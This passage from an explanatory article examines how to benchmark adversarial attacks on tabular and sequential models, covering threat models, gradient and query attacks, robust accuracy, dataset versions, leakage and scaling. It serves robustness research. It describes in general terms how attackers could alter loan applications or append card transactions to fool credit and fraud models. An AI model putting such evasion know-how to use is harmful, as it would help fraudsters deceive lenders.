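# Benchmarking adversarial attacks on tabular and sequential data: how to control for dataset, model and attack

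## Attacks on tables and sequences, and what a fair comparison requires

An adversarial attack alters an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The best-known attacks work on photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice makes the model misidentify the object. Much of the machine learning in banking, medicine and network security uses tabular or sequential data instead. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, with one row per customer, patient or connection. Sequential data are ordered lists of events, such as the payments on a card.

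Researchers have attacked models of tabular and sequential data for years, but their results are rarely comparable because the dataset, model, attack and scoring rule all change from one paper to the next. A benchmark, a common set of data, models and rules, should make results comparable. The rules for tabular data are still unsettled. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) found no universal measure of how well a model resists attack.

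### A loan application and a card history

Take an invented loan application:

| Income | Loan amount | Term | Monthly instalment | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $10,000 | 36 months | $332.14 | salaried |

Four columns hold numbers and one holds a category. The lender charges 1% interest a month, and the instalment follows from the other terms of the loan by the standard repayment formula, where $L$ is the loan amount, $r$ the monthly rate and $t$ the number of months:

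$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\, r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

Over 60 months, the same loan costs $222.44 a month, so a row with a 60-month term and a $332.14 instalment can't be a real loan from this lender. A constraint is a rule that every real record obeys, and an altered record is valid if it satisfies every constraint. The lender's model could wrongly predict repayment trouble for an altered version of a good application, or wrongly predict repayment for an altered version of a bad one. A determined applicant would try to cause the second error.

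The same bank also scores customers from their card payments:

| Event | Merchant category | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grocery store | $42.10 | Monday 18:05 |
| 2 | pharmacy | $13.50 | Tuesday 12:20 |
| 3 | cash machine | $200.00 | Friday 21:47 |
| 4 | bookstore | $18.99 | Saturday 11:02 |

The layout follows *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), which uses customer histories from three financial institutions, averaging between about 43 and 268 events per customer. The paper points out that an attacker can seldom insert an event at an arbitrary place in a history. A cardholder can't change past transactions but can make a new one, such as buying a cheap book, so most realistic attacks add events at the end.

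### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the loan example, applicants forge forms to get accepted, so an experiment that counts flips from "accept" to "reject" as successes is counting outcomes that no applicant wants.

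An attacker's knowledge of the model is usually classed as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, which measure the effect of a small change in each input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds a gray-box range in between, which includes attackers who know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

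Three papers call their setting black-box but give the attacker different access to the target model. In Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, the attacker receives the model's numerical score for each query. In Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), *Boundary on the Table*, the attacker receives only the predicted label. In Fursov and colleagues' main scenario, the attacker uses a substitute model trained on separate data and receives no output from the target while building the attack. A success rate from one of these settings is therefore little evidence of how an attack would perform in the other two.

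The attacker is limited in which columns they can change and by how much. Mutable columns are those the attacker could alter in practice. A loan applicant, for example, chooses the loan amount but not the lender's interest rate. The budget ε caps the size of the change under a stated distance $D$, so an altered record $x'$ must satisfy $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, no column may move by more than ε. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance across all columns, and $\ell_0$ counts how many columns changed. For a card history, the natural count is the number of edited or added events. In Concat FGSM, one of Fursov and colleagues' attacks, the attacker appends exactly *k* transactions and then adjusts them. Researchers still use this attack to test robustness, for instance in *Looking around you* (2025).

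*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which cap the size of the change to a record, from unbounded attacks, which have no cap and look for the smallest change that works. An unbounded attack can reach a success rate near 100% by moving records a long way, so its success rate means little without the distances. More generally, success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

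### How an attack finds the altered record

Gradient attacks need white-box access. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the slopes of the model's error and takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves the record back inside the budget:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

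Here $f$ is the quantity the attack tries to increase, $\eta$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted records, and $P_S$ moves a record back into that set.

Search-based attacks try combinations of changes and keep the promising ones, without using gradients. Kireev and colleagues treat possible records as points in a graph, where each link is a single change, and explore the most promising point first. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and retains the best.

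Query-based attacks get information about the model only from its outputs. Kazoom and colleagues' method enlarges a change to a record until the predicted label flips. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last version that kept the original label and the first that didn't. Finally, it moves columns back towards their original values as far as it can without undoing the flip.

These groups overlap, since Kireev and colleagues' graph search also uses answers to queries. An attacker can combine them by training a substitute network to imitate the target, running a gradient attack on the substitute, and trying the resulting adversarial examples on the target.

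### Accuracy before and after the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in its ideal form, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. For $n$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a classifier $F$ and a set of permitted changes $\Delta$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[F(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{for every}\ \delta \in \Delta\right]$$

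Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require accounting for every permitted change to each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this is computationally intractable in general, so experimenters run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. This count can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because a stronger attack might have broken some of the survivors. A robust accuracy of 60% may therefore reflect a good model or a badly tuned attack.

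Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 applications correctly and an attack flips 60 of those 80, so clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 20%. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives a success rate of 60/80, or 75%. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) divides by all inputs and counts any changed prediction, which gives a rate between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the 20 misclassified applications also changed class.

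### The image precedent, and where it stops

Image researchers had the same problem with badly tuned attacks and responded with a fixed protocol. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful change, and one only queries the model. Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published models, changing only the attack. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

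RobustBench, a public leaderboard, built on this by fixing the image datasets, the distance and the budget, and running AutoAttack on every entry. For the small images of CIFAR-10, it used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

A benchmark for tabular data can copy the discipline of image benchmarks but not their settings. A single budget works for every pixel because all pixels share a unit. With a single $\ell_\infty$ budget of 24 on the raw loan record, income can change by at most $24, or 0.05%, while the term can go from 36 months to 60. Rescaling the columns helps, but the choice of scale then determines how many dollars income can change by. Employment type is even harder to handle because there is no natural distance from "salaried" to "self-employed".

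Relations between columns cause a different problem. Most points close to the loan record are not possible loans: the instalment no longer matches the amount, or the applicant is 0.6 salaried and 0.4 self-employed. A model might fail only at such points, and no applicant could exploit those failures. Carlini and colleagues defend simple distance budgets by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. This is plausible for images, because any grid of permitted pixel values is an image, but less so for tables. NIST reports the same problem in network security, where two research groups found that attacks designed for continuous data produced infeasible records. A distance budget can also be too tight and exclude realistic attacks. Kireev and colleagues describe a fraudster who evades detection while raising a payment from $200 to $2,000,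 a large change that brings in ten times as much money.

Anyone can look at an altered photograph and confirm that it still shows the same thing, but Ballet and colleagues observe that reading a table row takes expert knowledge. They propose weighting each column's change by the column's importance, because they assume an expert checks the important columns first. Kireev and colleagues reject the premise. They consider it ill-posed to ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, and would instead measure what the change costs the attacker.

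The two approaches can rank the same forgery in opposite ways. A false income figure takes no effort to type, but it sits in the column that a loan officer reads first. It is a large change by the first measure and a nearly free one by the second, unless the cost includes the risk of detection, which Kireev and colleagues allow for. A small distance also doesn't guarantee an ordinary-looking record. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows FGSM producing records that visibly depart from the distribution of Adult, a widely used census dataset.

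RobustBench's entry rules exclude models whose gradients are zero, because gradient attacks fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, remain among the strongest models for tables, but their outputs change only in steps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere. A tabular benchmark with that rule would exclude the models that many banks use.

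### Changing one thing at a time

So the designers of a table benchmark have to choose their own settings and show how much each choice matters. The tools for this come from experimental design. A factor is anything the experimenter can set, such as the dataset, and its levels are the possible settings, such as loans and card fraud. A controlled comparison changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. Two factors are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can tell which one affected the result.

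Imagine two papers. The first runs attack P on a loan dataset and reports a success rate of 80%. The second runs attack Q on a card-fraud dataset and reports 50%. P looks stronger. But the question involves four numbers and the papers supply two, and the missing pair could be almost anything:

| Possible truth | P on loans (published) | Q on loans | P on cards | Q on cards (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
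| Only the dataset matters | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the attack matters | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Q is stronger on both | 80% | 95% | 35% | 50% |
| The stronger attack depends on the dataset | 80% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Every row is consistent with both papers. Crossing the factors, or running every level of one with every level of the other, would help because it fills in the two missing cells. More seeds or larger test sets would not help, since they would only make the two published numbers more precise.

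The last row contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. We measure it as a difference of differences. P beats Q by 20 points on loans and loses by 30 on cards, so the interaction is 20 − (−30) = 50 points. In the other three rows it is zero. With an interaction that large, which attack is stronger depends on the dataset, and an average across datasets is of little use. Here P averages 50% and Q 55%, which hides P's 20-point lead on loans.

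Which of two models is more robust can depend on the dataset. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that on botnet traffic, RLN had 94.1% robust accuracy and VIME, another neural network for tables, had 40.8%. On phishing addresses, RLN had 10.8% and VIME had 49.5%.

Testing every combination of dataset, model and attack setting needs many runs because the number of options for each factor multiplies. Nassiri and colleagues tested their prediction-time attack on two datasets with three models, five budgets and five random seeds, which makes 150 runs for a single attack. They also ran random noise at each budget as a control. If noise of the same size flips as many predictions as the attack does, the model is merely fragile and the attack has contributed nothing. The evaluation rules can also be a factor. *FraudBench* (2026), by Zeng, Bi and colleagues, keeps the data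 split, model, budget and seed constant and changes only how it applies the constraints.

Some cells must stay empty because the attack cannot run on the model or the data. A plain gradient attack cannot run on a tree ensemble, and an attack that appends events to a sequence cannot run on a table of loan applications. Empty cells can confound comparisons of averages. If a gradient attack's average covers only neural networks while a query attack's average also covers trees, the two averages differ in models as well as in attacks. A fair comparison averages only over the models that both attacks can run on.

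## Choosing datasets and fixing their versions

Attack results depend heavily on the dataset, so anyone comparing models or attacks has to decide which datasets to include and state exactly which version of each they used. Two recent benchmarks have no datasets in common because their rules for including them differ so much.

### Two benchmarks with no shared data

Simonetto and colleagues built TabularBench in 2024 to compare models under a single fixed attack. They admitted a dataset only if it was public, with clearly defined columns and preprocessing, and came from a real application rather than a simulation. It also needed two classes to predict and constraints linking its columns, either documented or inferable from the column definitions. After an extensive review, they found five that qualified:

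| Dataset | Task | Rows | Columns | Constraints | Share of rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Lending Club | score credit | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| Malware | detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5% |
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| WiDS | predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

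The constraint rule explains the restriction to two classes, since they found no public dataset with more classes and known constraints.

The benchmark includes five neural networks designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which learns which columns to weigh more heavily. RLN learns a separate penalty for each of its weights, STG learns gates that shut off unhelpful columns, and VIME trains partly without labels, by filling in masked values. Each network was trained on real records alone or mixed with one of six kinds of synthetic record, both with and without adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data. This makes 5 × 7 × 2 = 70 models per dataset, and the published results cover more than 200 models.

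TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, is designed mainly to compare attacks. It runs five attacks and a random-noise baseline on four models and eleven datasets. Each dataset had to pose a classification task, represent real-world use and have no more than 200 columns after encoding, but it didn't need to have constraints. The column limit alone would exclude TabularBench's botnet and malware data. Only three of the eleven datasets have categorical columns: Adult, COMPAS (criminal justice records) and Electricity. The other eight are purely numerical and range in size from 569 breast cancer records to a million particle collisions in Higgs. Two of them are the red and white halves of one wine dataset.

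He and colleagues' article, published online in November 2025, differs from its preprint in ways that matter to anyone citing it. The article sets the column limit at 200, while the preprint set it at 5,000. Both versions use the same eleven datasets, the widest of which has 105 columns, so neither limit can have affected the choice of datasets much. The preprint also swapped the labels "bounded" and "unbounded" when it listed the attacks, and only the article mentions averaging over five runs.

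### How an average hides a reversal

Simonetto and colleagues' main results for models without adversarial training or synthetic data show how much the dataset matters. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, on the class that an attacker would want to escape:

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | 95.3 | 94.1 | 40.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| Lending Club | 7.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 0.4 |
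| Malware | 94.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| URL | 8.9 | 10.8 | 49.5 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| WiDS | 45.9 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 5.3 |

STG beats RLN by 47.2 points on phishing addresses but trails it by 10.6 on intensive-care data, so the interaction between model and dataset is 57.8 points. Averaged over all five datasets, STG scores 70.0% and RLN 52.0%. A reader who saw only those averages would choose STG for intensive-care data as well, even though RLN does better there.

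On Lending Club, clean accuracy would not have revealed how much the five networks differ in robustness. Their accuracy ranges from 66.4% to 69.5% before the attack and from 0% to 53.6% after it.

The malware dataset shows little difference in robustness between models. The attack lowered no network's accuracy by more than two points, so the small differences in that row mostly reflect clean accuracy. All five networks may be robust, or the attack may be too weak on this dataset, which Simonetto and colleagues describe as the hardest of the five to attack because it has so many columns and each constraint involves most of them. An attack that fails on every model can't show which ones are more robust. Including such a dataset also shrinks the differences between models' average scores. Without malware, STG's lead over RLN grows from 18.1 points to 22.9. Simonetto and colleagues dropped the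 dataset from their later comparisons of defences.

### Why nearly every attack succeeds on Electricity

TabAttackBench has the opposite problem in places, because some of its datasets fall to almost everything. Besides FGSM and PGD, He and colleagues ran BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and two unbounded attacks. DeepFool estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps towards it, while C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack) trades the size of the change against the chance of an error. These are the success rates, in percent, against a plain neural network on six of the datasets, at the settings that He and colleagues chose as standard:

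| Dataset | Numerical + categorical columns | Noise | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 + 8 | 22 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 24 | 41 |
| COMPAS | 8 + 8 | 35 | 84 | 84 | 93 | 42 | 99 |
| Electricity | 7 + 1 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Higgs | 28 + 0 | 48 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| house_16H | 16 + 0 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| jm1 | 21 + 0 | 66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

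He and colleagues find more consistent patterns on numerical datasets than on mixed ones. On several numerical datasets, FGSM, BIM and PGD have nearly identical success curves. Electricity is a mixed dataset but behaves like the numerical ones. They suggest only that its feature distribution or decision boundaries make it especially susceptible.

Their detailed results suggest that Electricity's records lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the right direction is enough to alter the prediction. To fool the four models, DeepFool moved records by an average $\ell_2$ distance of only 0.04 to 0.10 on Electricity, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 on COMPAS and 0.30 to 0.41 on Adult. Random noise also had a larger effect on Electricity, raising the plain network's error rate by about 25 percentage points, compared with 5 on Adult.

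Column types probably matter too. Against the neural networks, every attack except PGD left the categorical columns almost unchanged. Eight of Adult's fourteen original columns are categorical, compared with one of Electricity's eight. But column types can't be the whole explanation. Half the columns of COMPAS are categorical, and most attacks still succeed there. PGD does alter categories, yet it did no better than FGSM against the plain network on Adult.

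The minimum rate also differs by dataset, because the rates include records that the model already misclassified. With logistic regression on jm1, C&W made no change to the data on average, yet its rate was 19.25%, exactly the model's clean error rate. The plain network's clean error is about 17% on Adult and 24% on Electricity, so some of the gap between those datasets existed before any attack.

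How hard Adult is to attack also depends on the model. FGSM's success rate on Adult was 30% against the plain network, 43% against TabTransformer, 90% against FT-Transformer (a newer attention-based model) and nearly 100% against logistic regression. He and colleagues write that the transformers were more robust than the other two models, especially on Adult. At this budget, however, the transformers were more robust than logistic regression but less robust than the plain network.

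### One name, several tables

Suppose two papers both report results on Lending Club, the records of a US online lender. They may have used quite different tables. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, took loans from 2014 and 2015 only, while two of the benchmarks started from more than a million loans:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Constraints |
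|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues, main text | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Simonetto and colleagues, appendix | 1,220,092 | 47 | 10 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,340,968 | 63 raw, 188 processed | instalment formula, inequalities, valid categories |
| Baviskar | 267,003 | not listed | not listed |

The first two rows come from the same paper, and a summary table in its appendix repeats the 28 columns. One-hot encoding, which replaces a category with a block of zeros and a single 1, may account for the extra columns, since the appendix lists 47 after encoding. Encoding doesn't explain why the main text lists nine constraints, all non-linear, while the appendix lists three linear and seven non-linear ones. The two parts also describe the prediction task differently. The main text describes the data as accepted and rejected credit requests, while in the appendix every record is an approved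 loan and the model predicts whether the borrower will repay it.

Lending Club isn't the only dataset with inconsistent documentation. Simonetto and colleagues give the intensive-care data 31 constraints in the main text and 30 in the appendix. Their appendix lists the phishing data under the heading "ISCX-URL2016" but describes a dataset that Hannousse and Yahiouche published in 2021. The main text calls all 14 of the phishing data's constraints linear, but in the appendix seven of them are if-then rules.

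These may be harmless slips, but anyone reproducing a result has to guess which description matches the file, and the guess can change the attack. If each column may move by up to 0.1, the largest straight-line distance is $0.1\sqrt{28} \approx 0.53$ with 28 columns and $0.1\sqrt{188} \approx 1.37$ with 188. But a longer list of constraints leaves the attacker with fewer valid records.

### Columns that give away the answer

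Leakage occurs when a model trains on information that it wouldn't have when making predictions. For example, a loan table might include a column for money recovered after a default. Only defaulted loans have an entry there, so a model can use the column to identify defaults without learning anything about credit risk.

The raw Lending Club file has 151 columns. Simonetto and colleagues removed those the lender wouldn't have at the time of the loan request, and they warn that many ready-made versions contain leaks that make predicting default trivial. On their own version, the five networks and XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, reach an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.72. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulted loan as riskier than a randomly chosen repaid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

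Leakage distorts measured robustness as well as accuracy. An attacker who may edit the leaked column can succeed by changing a value that doesn't exist yet when a real applicant fills in the form. If the rules forbid editing that column, the model can look almost invulnerable because the attacker can't change the one feature the model relies on.

### Random splits and splits by time

A random split assigns records to the training and test sets by chance. A stratified random split also keeps each class's share the same in both sets. A split by time trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, much as a lender uses a model trained on past loans to score new applications.

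Zeng et al. and He et al. use stratified random splits throughout, and Simonetto et al. do so for Lending Club. Zeng et al. state that they treat their financial data as static rather than as a forecasting problem. A random split puts loans from the same month in both the training and test sets, so the model is never tested on an economy or a type of customer that it hasn't seen. This may inflate its test accuracy, and might also inflate its measured robustness.

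None of the three benchmarks runs the same attack under both kinds of split, so they don't show how much the choice of split matters. Results from a split by time alone wouldn't show this either, because the later records may also have a different default rate or be harder to classify. A useful experiment would keep the model type and attack fixed, run both splits, and report clean and robust scores for each.

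### Robustness in calm and stressed markets

Baviskar tested whether credit models are easier to attack when the economy is under stress. The study grouped Lending Club loans by the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market. It classed loans made when the index was below 15 as calm and those made when it was above 20 as stressed, and discarded the rest. Baviskar trained a separate LightGBM model, a tree ensemble, on each group with the same settings, and used a separate test set of 2,000 loans for each. The attack was PGD with a budget of 0.1 and ten steps. Because trees have no useful gradients, the attack estimated slopes by changing each column by 0.0001 and measuring the effect on the output.

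| Measure | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUROC after attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Loss of AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected credit loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |

AUROC fell 1.97 times as much in the stressed group, and Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles the damage from an attack. The other two measures, accuracy and expected losses, worsened more in the calm group. The attack's effect on missed defaults depended on the cut-off. When the lender flagged the riskier half of loans, the attack raised the miss rate by 1.4 points in calm markets and by about 4 in stressed ones. When the lender flagged only the riskiest tenth, the increases were 4.3 and 4.1 points.

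The perfect clean scores are a bigger worry. Baviskar attributes them to highly separable features and treats them as a control showing that the stressed loans weren't harder to classify. But an AUROC of 1.0000 is very hard to believe on data where Simonetto and colleagues' best model reached 0.72. Leakage is the most likely explanation, but readers can't check because the paper doesn't list its columns. If the models did train on leaked columns, the experiment measured how easily an attack disturbs those columns in two periods, which is of little use to a lender.

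The design also changes several things at once. The calm model had 166,027 loans available and the stressed model 100,976, and each was tested only on loans from its own period. Testing both models on both periods, with equal amounts of training data, would distinguish a fragile model from a group of borrowers that is easy to attack. It is plausible that robustness varies with economic conditions, and the idea is worth testing, but this study is weak evidence for it.

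### Rare classes and anonymised columns

Class imbalance, where one class is much rarer than the other (as fraud usually is), makes accuracy nearly useless. After adversarial training on the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues' TabNet classified almost everything as legitimate, so it was 99.3% accurate but caught only 0.2% of the botnet traffic.

Class imbalance can leave even a large dataset with too few rare cases for a reliable test. Zeng and colleagues use a card-fraud dataset of 284,807 transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. They keep 10% of the rows to save computing time and test on a fifth of those, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. Each fraud therefore changes the detection rate by about ten percentage points. Before the attack, their plain neural network had a mean PR-AUC (area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking score suited to rare classes) of 0.683,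 with a standard deviation of 0.189 across three seeds. The attack lowered the mean to 0.598. That drop of 0.085 is less than half the standard deviation, so it is weak evidence about robustness. Testing on a fifth of the full dataset would have given them roughly 97 frauds.

The same card data illustrate a problem with anonymisation. To protect customers, the publishers used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace most of the original columns with weighted mixtures of them. A model can still learn from the mixtures, but nobody can say which ones a fraudster could alter or what rules their values must obey in a real transaction. Zeng and colleagues therefore define no meaningful constraints for this dataset and sensibly use it as a control, where checking validity should make no difference and makes none. An attack on these columns can show that a model is sensitive to small changes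 in its inputs, but not that a criminal could make those changes with a real card.

### What a dataset record must state

A benchmark should publish a record for each dataset that lets someone else rebuild the same table and judge what an attack on it means. Simonetto and colleagues' appendix comes fairly close for Lending Club:

| Entry | What the appendix states | What a full record would add |
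|---|---|---|
| Source | Kaggle copy with 151 columns | download date and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does |
| Rows | 1,220,092 loans, all marked "Fully paid" or "Charged Off" | first and last loan dates |
| Label | 1 for a loan charged off, 0 for one repaid | – |
| Columns | 47 after encoding, with none unavailable at the time of the request | names and types, with counts before and after encoding |
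| Constraints | 10 relations, plus ranges taken from the training data | each rule written as a formula |
| Mutability | 19 columns under the lender's control stay fixed | names of those columns |
| Split | random and stratified, about 915,000 training and 305,000 test loans | seed or list of row numbers |
| Rare class | 20% of loans charged off | number in the test set, here about 61,000 |

Code can supply some of the missing details. TabularBench's software loads Lending Club under the name "lcld_v2_iid", which identifies a version. The "iid" is the usual abbreviation for data drawn independently from one distribution. If a paper quotes such a name and the software release, readers don't have to guess whether the dataset has 28 columns or 47.

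## Encoding, scaling and the size of the permitted change

Two experimenters can use the same data and the same budget ε but give an attacker very different amounts of freedom. Models work on numbers, so the experimenter first turns each category into numbers (encoding), and usually also puts the numerical columns on a common scale (scaling). The budget normally applies to the converted record, so the changes it permits to a dollar amount or a job type depend on the encoding and scaling.

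### The same budget in dollars

Min-max scaling maps the lowest value in a column to 0 and the highest to 1. Standardisation subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the largest change to a column in its original units is

$$\varepsilon\,(\max - \min)\ \text{ with min-max scaling}, \qquad \varepsilon\, s\ \text{ with standardisation}.$$

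Suppose incomes in the loan data run from $0 to $200,000 with a standard deviation of $30,000. At ε = 0.1, the applicant who earns $48,000 can claim up to $68,000 under min-max scaling but only $51,000 under standardisation. Zeng and colleagues standardise, while He and colleagues use min-max scaling. Both run ten-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks at ε = 0.1, but on this column the attack by He and colleagues could change the income by nearly seven times as much.

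The ratio of range to standard deviation differs by column, so no single factor converts one budget into the other. The ratio is 6.7 for these incomes, but 2 for a loan term that is 36 months for half the borrowers and 60 months for the rest.

Min-max scaling is also very sensitive to extreme values. If a table of a million rows gains one applicant with an income of $10 million, ε = 0.1 then permits a change of $1 million. The standard deviation rises to about $31,600, so the limit under standardisation increases only from $3,000 to $3,160.

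Scaling also changes what the largest budgets permit. He and colleagues use budgets from 0.01 to 1. With min-max scaling, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 lets every column take any value in its observed range, whereas with standardisation the same budget would limit income to a change of $30,000.

### One distance across many columns

The choice of distance determines how an attacker can divide the permitted change between columns. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) introduced the attack that TabularBench uses in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. It runs a gradient attack first, then a genetic search on the records where the gradient attack fails. They cap the $\ell_2$ distance at 0.5 on every dataset and chose $\ell_2$ because they consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical columns.

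With min-max scaling, an attacker who uses an entire $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on income can change it by $100,000. Spreading the budget evenly over 47 columns allows a change of $0.5/\sqrt{47} \approx 0.073$ in each, or about $14,600 of income. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows a smaller maximum change to any single column but lets every column change by 0.1 at once, so neither budget is stricter in every case.

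Simonetto and colleagues also reran their attack at other budgets. These are some of the robust accuracies, in percent, for networks without adversarial training:

| Dataset | Network | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | STG | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Phishing addresses | VIME | 69.7 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| Intensive care | STG | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
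| Intensive care | RLN | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| Lending Club | STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

The gap in performance between two networks depends on the perturbation budget ε. As ε rises from 0.25 to 1, STG's lead over VIME on phishing addresses shrinks from 11.7 points to 0.2, while its lead over RLN on intensive-care data grows from 0.5 points to 8.7.

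TabularBench also probably contains an error in its intensive-care results. Its main table gives STG 50.3% at ε = 0.5, but Simonetto and colleagues' detailed results give 63.8%, the same as here. The 50.3% is VIME's score from the neighbouring column, so it looks like a copying error. With 63.8%, STG beats RLN on intensive-care data as well, and the apparent reversal between those two networks disappears.

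In the Lending Club rows, robust accuracy rises between ε = 1 and ε = 5. The models can't explain this, because every record the smaller budget permits is also available under the larger one, so the attack must have searched less well. This is probably because its gradient part starts with a step of 2ε and makes one of its two attempts from a random point inside the budget, which means a larger ε spreads the same ten steps over a much bigger region. A simple remedy is to count a record as broken at one budget if the attack has already broken it at a smaller one.

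### What it costs to change a category

An employment column might have three categories: salaried, self-employed and unemployed. One-hot encoding writes "salaried" as (1, 0, 0) and "self-employed" as (0, 1, 0). Switching between them changes two entries by 1 each, so the $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, regardless of the number of categories. An $\ell_0$ count over encoded columns is 2, even though the applicant changed only one answer.

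Ordinal encoding gives each category a whole number from 0 to $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of categories. After min-max scaling, the costs are quite different:

| Encoding | Change | $\ell_2$ cost | $\ell_\infty$ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | any category to any other | 1.41 | 1 |
| Scaled ordinal | between adjacent codes | $1/(K-1)$ | $1/(K-1)$ |
| Scaled ordinal | from first code to last | 1 | 1 |

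Ordinal codes suit education levels, but they impose arbitrary distances on unordered categories. For example, numbering the 50 US states alphabetically and scaling the codes to [0, 1] puts consecutive states 1/49, or about 0.02, apart. At ε = 0.1, an attack could then change an applicant's state from California to Florida, four places down the list, but not to Georgia, which is five places down. With one-hot encoding, the same budget would not allow either change.

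Standardising the zeros and ones also alters the measured size of a change. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, that entry has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching it from 0 to 1 counts as a change of about 10 instead of 1. Moving an applicant into a rare category therefore counts as a very large change, even though the applicant only ticks a different box.

With ordinary one-hot blocks, Simonetto and colleagues' budget of 0.5 would rule out every category change, because a single change moves a record by 1.41. Whether it does so in practice depends on how the software measures distance. In TabularBench, the same distance function guides the genetic search and checks the finished records. Simonetto and colleagues document $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions of this function, but they give no rule for measuring a category change, and they add that scalers and encoders can depend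 on the network. A reader therefore can't tell from the paper whether the attacker may change the purpose of a loan. The experiment at ε = 5 doesn't settle this either, because that budget is large enough for a category change but also allows much larger changes to the numerical columns.

### Learned embeddings

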